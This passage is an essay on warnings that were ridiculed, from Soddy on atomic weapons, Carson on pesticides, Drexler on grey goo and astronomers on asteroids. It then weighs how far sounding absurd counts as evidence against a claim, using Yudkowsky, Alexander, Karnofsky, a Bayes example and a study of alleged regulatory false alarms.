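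Soddy at first campaigned for research into tapping this energy, which he thought could benefit everyone, but he also saw a danger. In a lecture to the Royal Engineers, the British army's engineering corps, he said that whoever controlled its release would possess "a weapon by which he could destroy the earth if he chose". The passage in *The Origins of British Nuclear Culture, 1895–1939* (1995) shows that his warning was conditional. He said that all heavy matter might hold as much energy as radium, and that the weapon would exist only if somebody learned to tap it.

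Other people worried that an experimenter might accidentally blow up the planet. Physicists were joking about such an accident before the public had heard much about it. Rutherford remarked, apparently half in jest, that "some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares". W. C. D. Whetham, a colleague at Trinity College, Cambridge, got Rutherford's permission to include the idea in a popular 1904 textbook, but dismissed it there as "only a nightmare dream of the scientific imagination".

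Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium* gave H. G. Wells the idea for *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) praised its "magnificent flights of imagination" and traced the bomb to Soddy. In 1915, Soddy publicly warned about atomic war. He had seen what governments did with useful chemistry in the First World War, and he kept away from research that might bring atomic energy closer.

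The Nobel Prize-winning American physicist Robert Millikan believed new measurements had shown both the hopes and the fears about atomic energy to be unfounded. In *Available Energy*, Millikan (1928) mocked people who imagined a scientist "tinkering heedlessly, like the bad small boy" until he blew up the globe. He called the hope of running industry on atomic energy "a childish Utopian dream" and the fear of an explosion "a foolish bugaboo".

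Millikan based his argument on atomic masses. By Einstein's equation, a change in an atom releases energy only if the products weigh less than what was there before. Millikan compared these weights using a curve of precise atomic masses that Francis Aston of Cambridge had published in 1927. He concluded that no element with an atomic weight below about 100 could release energy by ejecting an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Such elements make up more than 99 per cent of matter, so nobody could set fire to ordinary rock or water by making its atoms decay. Radium and uranium do release energy this way, but Millikan thought them so scarce that they might at best keep a few street sellers of peanuts and popcorn in business.

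He also considered the opposite process, building heavier atoms out of hydrogen, which would release practically unlimited energy from the hydrogen in the sea. But he inferred from his work on cosmic rays that this happened only in the extreme cold between the stars, and he saw "not even a remote likelihood" that people could ever use it.

Millikan was right that nobody could detonate the Earth by making common atoms decay, but he was wrong about the weapon. He had considered heavy atoms that lose a small piece, but uranium can also split into two large pieces, which releases roughly forty times as much energy per atom. The scarcity of uranium is a serious obstacle to replacing coal, but a bomb that can destroy a city needs little of it. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than one kilogram of it split. Building atoms out of hydrogen turned out to be what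 powers the stars, and the United States used it in a bomb in 1952.

Millikan (1930) returned to the subject in *Alleged Sins of Science*, a Scribner's Magazine article that named Soddy and called the danger Soddy had raised a hobgoblin. The Waikato Times, a New Zealand newspaper, used the headline *Science Will Save Mankind* for its report of an address in which Millikan made the same case. Critics had accused science of "giving children matches to play with", and Millikan admitted that some of those critics were scientists. He answered that it was "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of atomic energy for people to tap. Anyone who feared that "some bad boy among the scientists" would blow up the Earth could therefore "sleep in peace", because the Creator had put "fool-proof elements into His handiwork".

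Millikan went from calling the danger "highly improbable" to telling people they could "sleep in peace", without saying how improbable he thought it was. That advice makes sense only if the probability is practically zero. He also aimed his joke at the exploding planet, the version of the danger he could refute. Soddy had partly invited this by talking of destroying the Earth, but a far less destructive weapon would still justify his warning.

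### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's red light

Lord Rutherford made the most famous dismissal of atomic energy on 11 September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. He was not replying to a warning. *Atomic Transmutation* (A. F., 1933), a report in Nature, notes that he had opened a similar discussion in 1907, to which Lord Kelvin contributed. Before making his own prediction about atomic energy, Rutherford reminded his audience that Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible in that discussion, and that physicists had since transmuted many atoms.

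Reports of Rutherford's words differ. In the best-known version, he said that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. That was true, because physicists then had to fire enormous numbers of particles to hit a few nuclei, and used far more energy than they got back. In the version his biographer printed, Rutherford said people were not likely "ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. *Splitting of the Atom* (Otago Daily Times, 1933) went further and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The cautious version was only about the present, while the stronger prediction lasted until Enrico Fermi's team ran a reactor in Chicago nine years later.

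In every version of the remark, Rutherford was mocking people who hoped for a source of power. Separately, in a broadcast lecture, he correctly rejected the theory that splitting atoms might set off an explosion and destroy the universe.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He had read *The World Set Free* the year before and taken it as fiction. Decades later, he recalled that he was pondering Rutherford's remark at a red light and saw a possible way round it as he crossed the street. Rutherford's objection assumed that experimenters had to supply every particle. A reaction could supply its own if an atom of some element split when it absorbed one neutron, an uncharged particle from the nucleus, and emitted two. Those two could split two more atoms, which would emit four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings,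 the total number of splits would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, but only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He told several physicists about the idea but could not interest them. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction. Because Wells had shown him what it might lead to, he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He also tried to raise £2,000 to pay someone to test all 92 elements.

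Nobody can check what Szilard thought at a kerb in 1933, but his patent dates the idea to within months. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium splits, and early in 1939 other experimenters confirmed that it gives off extra neutrons. Most physicists who followed those results then accepted that a bomb might be possible, but the public did not find out until August 1945.

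### Silent Spring

Rachel Carson was a marine biologist who had worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service and written bestselling books about the sea. Her *Silent Spring* appeared in The New Yorker in June 1962 and as a book that September. She argued that farmers and officials were spraying long-lasting insecticides, such as DDT, with little idea of where the chemicals went.

One of Rachel Carson's main examples in *Silent Spring* was Clear Lake in California. In the 1950s, officials treated the lake with DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats. They used about 0.02 parts per million, which seemed too little to hurt anything else. Plankton in the lake then contained about 5 parts per million, the fish that ate plankton contained more, and the fat of dead grebes, which eat fish, contained 1,600, or 80,000 times the concentration in the water. A chemical that breaks down slowly and collects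 in fat can therefore kill animals at the top of the food chain even if the dose in the water is harmless.

Carson also argued that insects would evolve resistance, and she suggested that pesticides were causing cancer. She did not ask for a general ban, writing, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used." But she opened the book with a fable about a town where no birds sang, livestock died, and children suddenly fell ill while playing and died within a few hours. She explained at the end that no single town had suffered all these misfortunes, but that each had happened somewhere.

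The fable was easy to parody. In October 1962 the chemical company Monsanto published "The Desolate Year" in its magazine and sent copies to newspapers. Imitating Carson's style, it describes a year in which America has no pesticides and insects overrun its farms and homes. "The Desolate Year" argues that pests destroy food and spread disease, so giving up pesticides would have terrible consequences. That is correct, and it would have been a strong reply to someone who wanted to abolish pesticides, but Carson had said plainly that she didn't. The parody also doesn't address how the grebes died.

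Other critics mixed reasons with contempt. Robert White-Stevens, a biochemist at the chemical company American Cyanamid, said on CBS television that if people followed Carson's teachings, "we would return to the Dark Ages". He also called her main claims gross distortions that no experiment supported, a charge that other scientists could at least check. Time magazine's review called her case "hysterically overemphatic". A reader wrote to The New Yorker that it was just like a woman to be "scared to death of a few little bugs", but gave no reason to doubt anything in the book.

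President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee set up a panel on pesticides, which reported in May 1963. The panel agreed with the industry that pesticides had greatly helped farming and public health and should stay in use, but it also agreed with Carson that residues were turning up in wildlife and people and that officials knew too little about the long-term effects. It recommended eventually eliminating persistent toxic pesticides, and said that people had generally been unaware of how toxic pesticides were until *Silent Spring*. Because the president's own scientists now shared some of Carson's concerns, it was harder for critics to dismiss her as hysterical.

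The timing may have helped Rachel Carson. In July 1962, after *Silent Spring* had run in a magazine but before it came out as a book, Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad and had nearly gone on sale in the United States. The news made it harder to assume that a chemical was safe because a company sold it, although it was not evidence about DDT.

Carson died in 1964, before the best evidence against DDT was published. In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe reported that the eggshells of peregrine falcons and other birds of prey had thinned since the late 1940s, when DDT came into wide use. Later research confirmed that DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, thins the shells of some species so that they crack in the nest. The US government banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The number of bald eagle pairs nesting in the 48 contiguous states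 rose from about 400 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007, although laws against shooting eagles and destroying their habitat also helped.

Later evidence has given less support to her chapters on cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic, but found only limited evidence from studies of people. Critics have also blamed her for deaths from malaria, because DDT kills the mosquitoes that carry it. But the American ban exempted public health uses, and the 2001 international treaty that restricts DDT still lets countries use it against malaria.

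Unlike Soddy, Carson was warning largely about harm that had already begun. Her critics could test her claims by counting dead robins and measuring the pesticide in them. This probably explains why an official panel could report on her main claims within a year, while Soddy's remained speculation for four decades.

### Grey goo

Of these warnings, only K. Eric Drexler's has not come true. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler, an American engineer, described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting atoms where their designers wanted them. An assembler could also copy itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, one assembler would become two after 1,000 seconds, four after 2,000, and more than 68 billion after ten hours. Drexler pointed out that this growth would stop when the raw materials ran out.

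In *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler worried about assemblers that could find raw materials anywhere, as bacteria do. Tough, omnivorous ones might outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He reported that this threat had become known as the "gray goo problem", and concluded that people could not risk certain kinds of accident with such machines. Most of the book is about what assemblers could do for medicine, industry and space travel.

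The fear spread widely after April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in Wired magazine. That same month the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who accepted that such machines might be possible, published calculations of how fast they could work. Taking living matter apart releases heat, so machines that ate the biosphere quickly would warm it enough for people to notice. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish, rather than the days Drexler had described, and that would leave time to respond.

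Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, denied that anyone could build robots that assemble things atom by atom. In Scientific American in 2001, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers", and he gave two reasons. The first was lack of space, which he called the problem of fat fingers. In an ordinary chemical reaction, 5 to 15 atoms near the site all affect one another within a space about a nanometre across. A machine that controlled the reaction would need a finger for each of them, and the fingers would not fit because they are made of atoms too. The second reason was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one of them might not come off.

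Drexler replied in an exchange of letters that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003. He said he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, much as ribosomes in living cells join amino acids into proteins. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that cells don't produce steel or silicon chips. If Drexler's machines used some other chemistry, he wanted to know which one. Drexler pointed to his technical work on chemistry without solvents, but this did not satisfy Smalley.

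Neither Smalley nor Drexler proved his case. Smalley claimed that assemblers are impossible, but he had shown only that one kind would fail. Drexler could point to cells as proof that molecular machines can copy themselves, but cells don't prove that engineers can build artificial ones out of tougher materials. Bacteria also give some reason to doubt the grey goo scenario, because they have been copying themselves and eating whatever they can for more than three billion years without destroying the biosphere.

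Smalley ended by changing the subject. He described visiting a school where many pupils had written about self-replicating machines in their essays on nanotechnology, and he accused Drexler and his associates of having "scared our children". He promised that there would be "no such monster as the self-replicating mechanical nanobot of your dreams". Children's fear is a reason to speak carefully, but it has no bearing on his technical objection that a machine's "fingers" would stick to the atoms they were moving.

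Meanwhile grey goo had become a joke. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about nanotechnology and associated him with the phrase. The following year he wrote in the Independent on Sunday that he had never used it, and that beliefs about robots devouring the planet belonged in "the realms of science fiction". He was concerned that nobody was paying enough attention to ordinary risks from very small particles. Because the mockery had linked anyone who raised those risks to grey goo, he had to reject that idea before people would listen to his other concerns.

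The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering investigated nanotechnology at the British government's request and reported in July 2004. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and recommended that regulators concentrate on manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes, which workers might breathe in. Evidence for this concern came in 2008, when researchers in Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes caused the same kind of inflammation in mice as asbestos fibres.

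By then Drexler had revised his own warning. He told Nature that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that a molecular factory need not contain any machine that can copy itself, move about or live off natural materials. It could sit on a desk and stop working when someone unplugged it. Runaway replicators would then result from a difficult and deliberate project, which they said governments should prohibit. They considered ordinary weapons made with the same technology a more serious worry.

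So Drexler withdrew his warning about an accident but kept the one about deliberate misuse. He changed his mind because he had found a better design that did not need the dangerous feature, not because of any experiment or disaster. Smalley's objection about fingers had little to do with it. The accident Drexler described in 1986 looks like a false alarm, but that judgment is tentative because nobody has built an assembler of either kind. The warning about misuse remains untested for the same reason.

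### The giggle factor

Almost nobody disputed the physics behind astronomers' warnings about asteroids. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) traces the idea of dangerous comets to Edmond Halley in the seventeenth century. By the 1940s astronomers knew of three asteroids that crossed the Earth's orbit and could roughly estimate how often such asteroids hit. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs, and in 1981 NASA sponsored a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on what a collision would do to people. These two events persuaded many more scientists to take the danger seriously.

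People outside the field laughed, a reaction that Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, called "the giggle factor". The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* quotes an interview in which he recalled that people would laugh and say, "Yeah, when was the last time?" These accounts don't name the people who laughed. Almost everything known about them comes from the astronomers they annoyed, who may have remembered ridicule better than polite questions.

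"When was the last time?" is a weak reason to dismiss the risk of an asteroid impact. Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, put the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across would hit the Earth during the century at 0.02 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one such impact during 5,000 years of written history is about 1 per cent. The absence of any recorded impact is therefore almost as likely if Chapman's figure is right as if the danger is zero, so it hardly helps to choose between them.

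Astronomers claimed only a small chance of catastrophe. Chapman put the probability that an object more than 3 kilometres across, which could destroy civilisation, would hit the Earth below 1 in 50,000 for the century, or 1 in 5 million for a year. If it killed 5 billion people, that would still average up to 1,000 deaths a year. He thought objects more than 10 kilometres across, which could wipe out humanity, were so unlikely to arrive that officials need not consider them. Sceptics who ridiculed the end of the world were therefore dismissing the one risk that the astronomers also set aside. For objects above 30 metres, which can flatten a forest or a town, Chapman gave a 40 per cent chance of an impact during the century.

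In the late 1980s better telescopes began to reveal asteroids passing about as close as the Moon. According to Chapman's 2004 review, these near misses made headlines and led an aerospace organisation and the US Congress to press NASA to study the threat. In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed the Spaceguard Survey, an international search for dangerous objects, which took its name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. It aimed to find large asteroids decades before impact, when a slight push would make them miss.

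In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year earlier, and millions of people saw pictures of the explosions. NASA redefined the survey afterwards, and in 1998 it committed to finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across.

Congress had asked for a study, and the workshop had delivered a plan, before anyone discovered the comet, and the ridicule continued after the impact. Six years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that astronomers were still struggling with the giggle factor and that NASA was years behind schedule because it was spending only $2 million a year. NASA had also just withdrawn a prediction that an asteroid might hit in 2030, its second such reversal in two years, which is unlikely to have helped. *'Giggle factor' is no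 laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003) quotes Stefan Michalowski of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, who said that the giggle factor was still "the biggest barrier we have".

Arguments and the near misses seem to have been enough to get the danger studied. The explosions on Jupiter probably helped turn a plan into a commitment by letting people picture an impact, though nobody can separate their effect from that of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two Hollywood films about impacts that came out in 1998. Astronomers learned little from the explosions about how often the Earth is hit, because Jupiter is far larger and attracts many more comets. The money came later still. According to The Dish's source, NASA's spending on the search grew over about ten years from practically nothing to more than $20 million a year.

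By 2015 astronomers had found 868 of an estimated 980 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, according to Astronomy's *Why the asteroid threat should be taken seriously* (2015). None of the large ones they have tracked is on course to hit the Earth this century, so the search ruled out most of the danger from large asteroids without anyone having to deflect one. This doesn't mean the warning was false, since the astronomers had claimed only a small chance of an impact, and the search was meant to find out whether one was coming this century.

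Smaller asteroids are harder to find, and astronomers had located only about 15 per cent of those between 100 and 300 metres across. In February 2013, one about 20 metres across exploded near Chelyabinsk in Russia with the energy of about 500 kilotons of TNT. The shock wave broke windows across the city and injured nearly 1,500 people. Even so, when scientists and celebrities announced an Asteroid Day in December 2014, some astronomy enthusiasts angrily accused them of exaggerating the danger. Unlike ridicule, this was a claim about the size of the danger, which astronomers can check with telescopes.

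The Los Angeles Times editorial that told readers to stop snickering at asteroid warnings also called deflecting an asteroid "the stuff of fantasy" and joked that it was a premise for a Bruce Willis film. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

### The cases compared

| Warning | The ridicule | Reasons given with it | What happened | What changed minds |
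|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soddy: atomic energy could become a weapon | Millikan: a "foolish bugaboo" and a hobgoblin | Yes. They ruled out an exploding planet but not a bomb | Atomic bombs in 1945; the planet cannot explode in the way some feared | Experiments in 1939 for physicists, Hiroshima for the public |
| Carson: persistent pesticides build up and kill wildlife | Monsanto's parody; "hysterically overemphatic" | Some, mostly against a total ban that she had not proposed | Later research confirmed the harm to birds; evidence on cancer is weaker | Her book, the 1963 inquiry and later studies of eggshells |
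| Drexler: self-copying machines could consume the biosphere | Smalley: "no such monster"; newspaper jokes about grey goo | Yes, but they did not rule out every design | Nobody has built such a machine | Drexler's own later designs, which did not need self-copying |
| Astronomers: a large asteroid could hit the Earth | "When was the last time?" | Hardly any | Searches found most of the large ones, and none is due to hit this century | Calculations and near misses, then perhaps the impacts on Jupiter |

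In all four disputes, people laughed most at the most extreme version of the warning, while a more modest version held up better: a bomb rather than an exploding planet, using fewer pesticides rather than none, inhaled particles rather than grey goo, and broken windows in a city rather than the end of the world. Soddy and Drexler supplied the extreme version themselves, but in the pesticide dispute it came from a critic, Monsanto. In each case someone eventually examined the details and found which parts of the warning were sound, as also happened with the warning about black holes at CERN. The table cannot show how often mocked warnings come true, because these cases were chosen for their good records, and a warning that was rightly laughed at and forgotten would have left hardly any.

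## How much does it count against a warning that it sounds absurd?

It must count somewhat against a warning that it sounds absurd, but it is hard to say how much. Someone who never trusted the reaction that makes people laugh at horoscopes and perpetual motion machines would have to investigate every chain letter he received. But people were wrong to laugh at warnings about atomic bombs and asteroids.

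In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the absurdity heuristic, which treats what sounds absurd as false. He compares it to representativeness, a habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles typical cases. For example, nobody has seen an egg unscramble itself, so the idea sounds absurd and nobody expects it to happen.

Yudkowsky suspects that people react more strongly to a strange claim when it is part of a plan or an offer. Someone who says he saw a little blue man in the street may get an odd look. If he asks for your wallet and promises that the little blue man will bring you a pot of gold, he sounds like a swindler. People who warn about a technology often ask for money or restrictions, which may be one reason their warnings attract so much scorn.

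### When the rule of thumb fails

Yudkowsky credits Robin Hanson with the point that a heuristic need not be a bias. Nearly everything falls when someone lets go of it, so a person who scoffs at reports of things falling upwards will almost always be right. Helium balloons are an exception. Yudkowsky argues that the heuristic becomes a bias when people use it in circumstances where they had reason to expect it to fail, and he describes three.

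Someone who makes an absurd-sounding claim may know the law that governs the case. A physicist who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise should believe the calculation, however odd the result sounds. Yudkowsky also mentions Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer who was accused of fraud in 1913. He had sold shares on the "absurd and deliberately misleading" claim that radio would soon carry voices across the Atlantic. Two years later, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

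The evidence may also be abstract while the impression it contradicts is vivid. Yudkowsky believes studies have shown that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, and he thinks some people reject this only because it conflicts with the simple rule that medicine cures. The studies are open to dispute, but repeating the rule is not evidence against them.

Finally, the subject may change so much that its familiar features are a poor guide. This matters most for warnings about technology, because the future, Yudkowsky thinks, usually looks absurd from fifty years away. He does not conclude that anything can happen. As far as anyone knows, he writes, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One of his readers replied that nuclear reactions did break the law as people understood it in 1850, and that physicists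 kept it by counting mass as a form of energy. Even a well-established law may need amending, although the amended law still rules out perpetual motion machines.

### Worse than "I don't know"

Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" at predicting the future. Maximum entropy means treating every possibility as equally likely, so a yes-or-no question gets fifty-fifty odds. He thinks people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to cry "Absurd!"

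Another reader doubted this because things that sounded absurd a century ago and then happened are a "highly self-selected sample". A fair test, he said, would cover every prediction people made. He remembered a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had come true or nearly true. The people who made them presumably found them plausible, so plausibility seems to have been some evidence that a prediction would come true.

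A simple way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Suppose one of ten strange claims comes true. Someone who called them all absurd, meaning that each had a 1 per cent chance, scores about 0.009 (0.99 nine times over, multiplied by 0.01). Someone who gave each a 10 per cent chance scores about 0.039, roughly four times as much. Someone who said "I don't know", meaning fifty-fifty each time, scores only about 0.001, so the person who called every claim absurd was overconfident but still did much better than that.

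If two of the ten claims come true, the person who called them absurd scores about 0.00009, far worse than someone who gave each claim a fifty-fifty chance. The two methods break even when about 15 per cent of the claims are true. So Yudkowsky is right about verdicts of this kind only if more than 15 per cent of the claims that people dismissed this firmly came true. Nobody seems to have counted, but 15 per cent seems too high given how many prophecies failed and how many inventions proved worthless over the last few centuries.

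Yudkowsky observes that many things that happened would have sounded absurd beforehand. This is evidence about how often true claims sound absurd, but the accuracy of dismissing a claim as absurd depends on how often absurd-sounding claims are true. That rate could still be low, just as few lottery tickets win even though every winner bought one.

The doubting reader later noticed that people were using "absurd" to mean either that a claim seems implausible on the surface or that its probability is tiny, perhaps less than 1 in 1,000. He thought surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, but could never by itself justify such a tiny probability for a forecast about the distant future. That seems right, and it leaves most of Yudkowsky's argument intact.

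### Every argument stops somewhere

Scott Alexander believes that AI is dangerous, which many people find absurd, so he had a reason to distrust the habit of rejecting ideas because they sound absurd. But he had also made fun of Neom, a Saudi building project that he described as a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. When a reader objected, he defended himself in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022).

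Alexander's defence is that every argument rests at some level on a judgement of absurdity. If he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that by studying Saudi construction costs, but then he would be assuming that they have no secret technology, and investigating that would require yet another assumption. He writes that someone who questions none of his assumptions is a bigot, but that trying to question them all would never end.

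Alexander suggests that a writer stop at the first level the audience accepts. Hardly any of his readers thought Neom was a good idea, so pointing to it was enough. It would not have been enough if they had been divided. When Alexander was young, a friend recommended a book full of studies that supposedly proved extrasensory perception. He searched for rebuttals and found only people calling the idea absurd, and their pages cluttered search results that could have given him real arguments.

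The regress shows that nobody can do without such judgements, but some are much better than others. "The Saudis have no secret way to build at a tenth of the usual cost" has good support, since anyone with such a method could make a fortune by selling it. "That tower is ridiculous" rests only on the speaker's reaction. If Alexander had made the calculation, he would have replaced a judgement about something unfamiliar with one about something familiar, and given critics something to check. An audience can also agree too early. Many of Millikan's listeners were probably content to hear that the Creator had made the elements foolproof.

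Alexander admits that his rule for writers does not help a person who is thinking alone. A man who hears about evolution and immediately decides that monkeys cannot turn into people doesn't know that he has stopped thinking too soon. Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. People can record their predictions, and if a third of the things they give a 1 per cent chance happen, they know that they dismiss things too quickly. They can also occasionally check something they are sure of, and listen when someone they trust tells them to look again.

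Alexander also recommends asking why a claim came up at all. Someone who idly wonders whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 can dismiss the idea, because nothing suggested that number over any other. Neom came up because the Saudi government planned to spend $500 billion on it. Anyone who calls it absurd has to explain why a government would do that. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and his advisers are afraid to disagree. He dislikes this kind of reasoning, because people can nearly always invent a discreditable motive for someone else's belief. It is still a good question to ask about a warning, because if well-informed people with little to gain are worried, a listener who finds the worry absurd also has to explain why they are worried.

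### Silly ideas and wild ones

An idea can seem absurd for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Anders Sandberg, one of the Oxford researchers who questioned the collider's safety reports, distinguishes four kinds of silliness in a post on the Practical Ethics blog. An idea is epistemically silly if it is nonsense, offends common sense, has a very low prior probability or lacks credible support. It is practically silly if knowing the answer would change nothing for the listener. It is socially silly if taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish or link them to low-status people, and politically silly if discussing it would harm the community or violate something its members hold sacred.

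Only epistemic silliness bears on whether a warning is true. A listener may not be able to tell which kind of silliness he is reacting to, and Sandberg thinks people seldom estimate a probability anyway. He adds that silliness is contagious. When researchers in Cambridge announced a project on risks to human survival, newspapers illustrated it with red-eyed robots and called it a "Terminator centre". The researchers also planned to study other dangers that had nothing to do with the film.

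Sandberg likens the reaction against absurd-sounding claims to disgust. It filters out a lot of nonsense, but it is suited to claims about things people have experienced. He advises a researcher with a strange conclusion to lead people to it one sensible step at a time, though he admits this may take a lifetime.

Holden Karnofsky argues that on some questions every answer sounds absurd. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), he says that advanced AI could lead to explosive growth this century, after which people or their digital descendants might settle the whole galaxy. He calls this view "wild" and says that for years he thought it more likely that he had delusions of grandeur than that he was right.

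But Karnofsky thinks the alternatives are wild too. A "conservative" might expect people to settle the galaxy in 100,000 years. On a chart covering billions of years, the gap between that date and Karnofsky's is narrower than a pixel, so the conservative also believes that humanity is living at an extraordinary moment. A "skeptic" might say that people will never settle the galaxy. According to Karnofsky, that takes wild confidence about the limits of technology, the certainty of extinction or the behaviour of aliens. He puts the chance that it never happens at more than 50 per cent, but says he would feel strange calling that overwhelmingly likely.

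If every possible answer sounds absurd, then sounding absurd cannot help anyone choose between them. Karnofsky makes a good case that this is true of whether people will ever settle the galaxy, but it is less clearly true of when. Someone who is sure that the expansion will begin within 100,000 years, but has no idea in which century, should give this century a 1 in 1,000 chance. On Karnofsky's chart, that view looks the same as the view that the expansion will begin this century, but the two differ enormously about the next hundred years. To support the second view, he needs evidence about AI itself, which he promises for later posts.

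### Absurdity in Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule specifies how much to change a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is that a claim sounds absurd. The numbers in this example are invented.

Imagine 100,000 claims of danger, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) are true and 99,000 are false. Suppose that 90 per cent of the false claims, or 89,100, sound absurd. How strongly a listener should believe a claim that sounds absurd then depends on how many of the true claims also sound absurd.

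| Share of true claims that sound absurd | True claims that sound absurd | False claims that sound absurd | Chance that an absurd-sounding claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 900 | 89,100 | 1 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 600 | 89,100 | about 0.7 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 50 | 89,100 | about 0.06 per cent |

Suppose a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being true before we consider how it sounds, and about 90 per cent of false warnings sound absurd. If true warnings sound absurd equally often, sounding absurd is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 1 per cent. If 60 per cent of true warnings sound absurd, the probability falls to about 0.7 per cent, a change too small to matter for most decisions. If 5 per cent do, it falls about eighteenfold, to roughly 0.06 per cent.

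In all three cases an absurd-sounding claim is very probably false, but mainly because 99 per cent of the claims were false to begin with. Someone who says "it sounds absurd, and such claims are nearly always wrong" may be right even if the way the claim sounds is no evidence against it. If a listener started at 1 per cent only because the claim sounded strange, lowering the figure again for its strangeness would count the same evidence twice.

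The survey of the town's dam was worth paying for at any probability above about 1 in 3,000, so even the lowest figure, about 1 in 1,800, would have justified it.

So Yudkowsky and Alexander can both be right about different subjects. Sounding absurd is stronger evidence against a claim when true claims on that subject rarely sound absurd. For warnings of new dangers, we still need to find out what share are true (the base rate) and what share of the true ones sounded absurd.

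### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should sometimes act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it exists. Its critics say it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out to be imaginary. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examines this complaint using 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) explains the method and prints the whole list. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, but most of the cases came from a few works by critics of regulation.

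They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more on their scale) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they turned to national agencies and then to scientific journals.

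| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

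The other three false alarms concerned irradiated food, a disease of maize and swine flu. In early 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was clearly wrong given what scientists knew, since no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. In their terms, a warning can be a false alarm even if it was sensible to act on it.

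Hansen and Tickner conclude from their count that fear of false alarms is misplaced. That conclusion is too strong, because their definition makes it very hard for an alarm to count as false. Scientists can seldom show that something is harmless, and Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Many of the 32 unsettled cases may therefore be false alarms that nobody can prove false. The definition also leaves out every scare that regulators ignored, including the one about MMR, which was false and did harm. But the scares that regulators ignored also include the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

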